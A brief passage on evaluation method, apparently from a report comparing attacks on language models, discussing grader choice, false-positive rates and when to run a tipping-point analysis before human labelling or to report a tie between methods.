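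Selective replacement is fair for comparing models that face the same attacks, because each category uses the same grader for every model. It is a poor basis for ranking attacks, since one attack might be graded by a keyword rule and another by a language model.

Human labels cost much more than the tipping-point analysis, so it makes sense to run the analysis first. If two methods are 30 points apart and the grader's false positive rate is known to be below 5% on both, false positives can't explain the gap, and the team can use its labels to look for misses. If the methods are 2 points apart, even 16 hours of labelling may not settle their order. Reporting a tie is then more accurate than ranking them, and a developer could choose between them on cost or usefulness.
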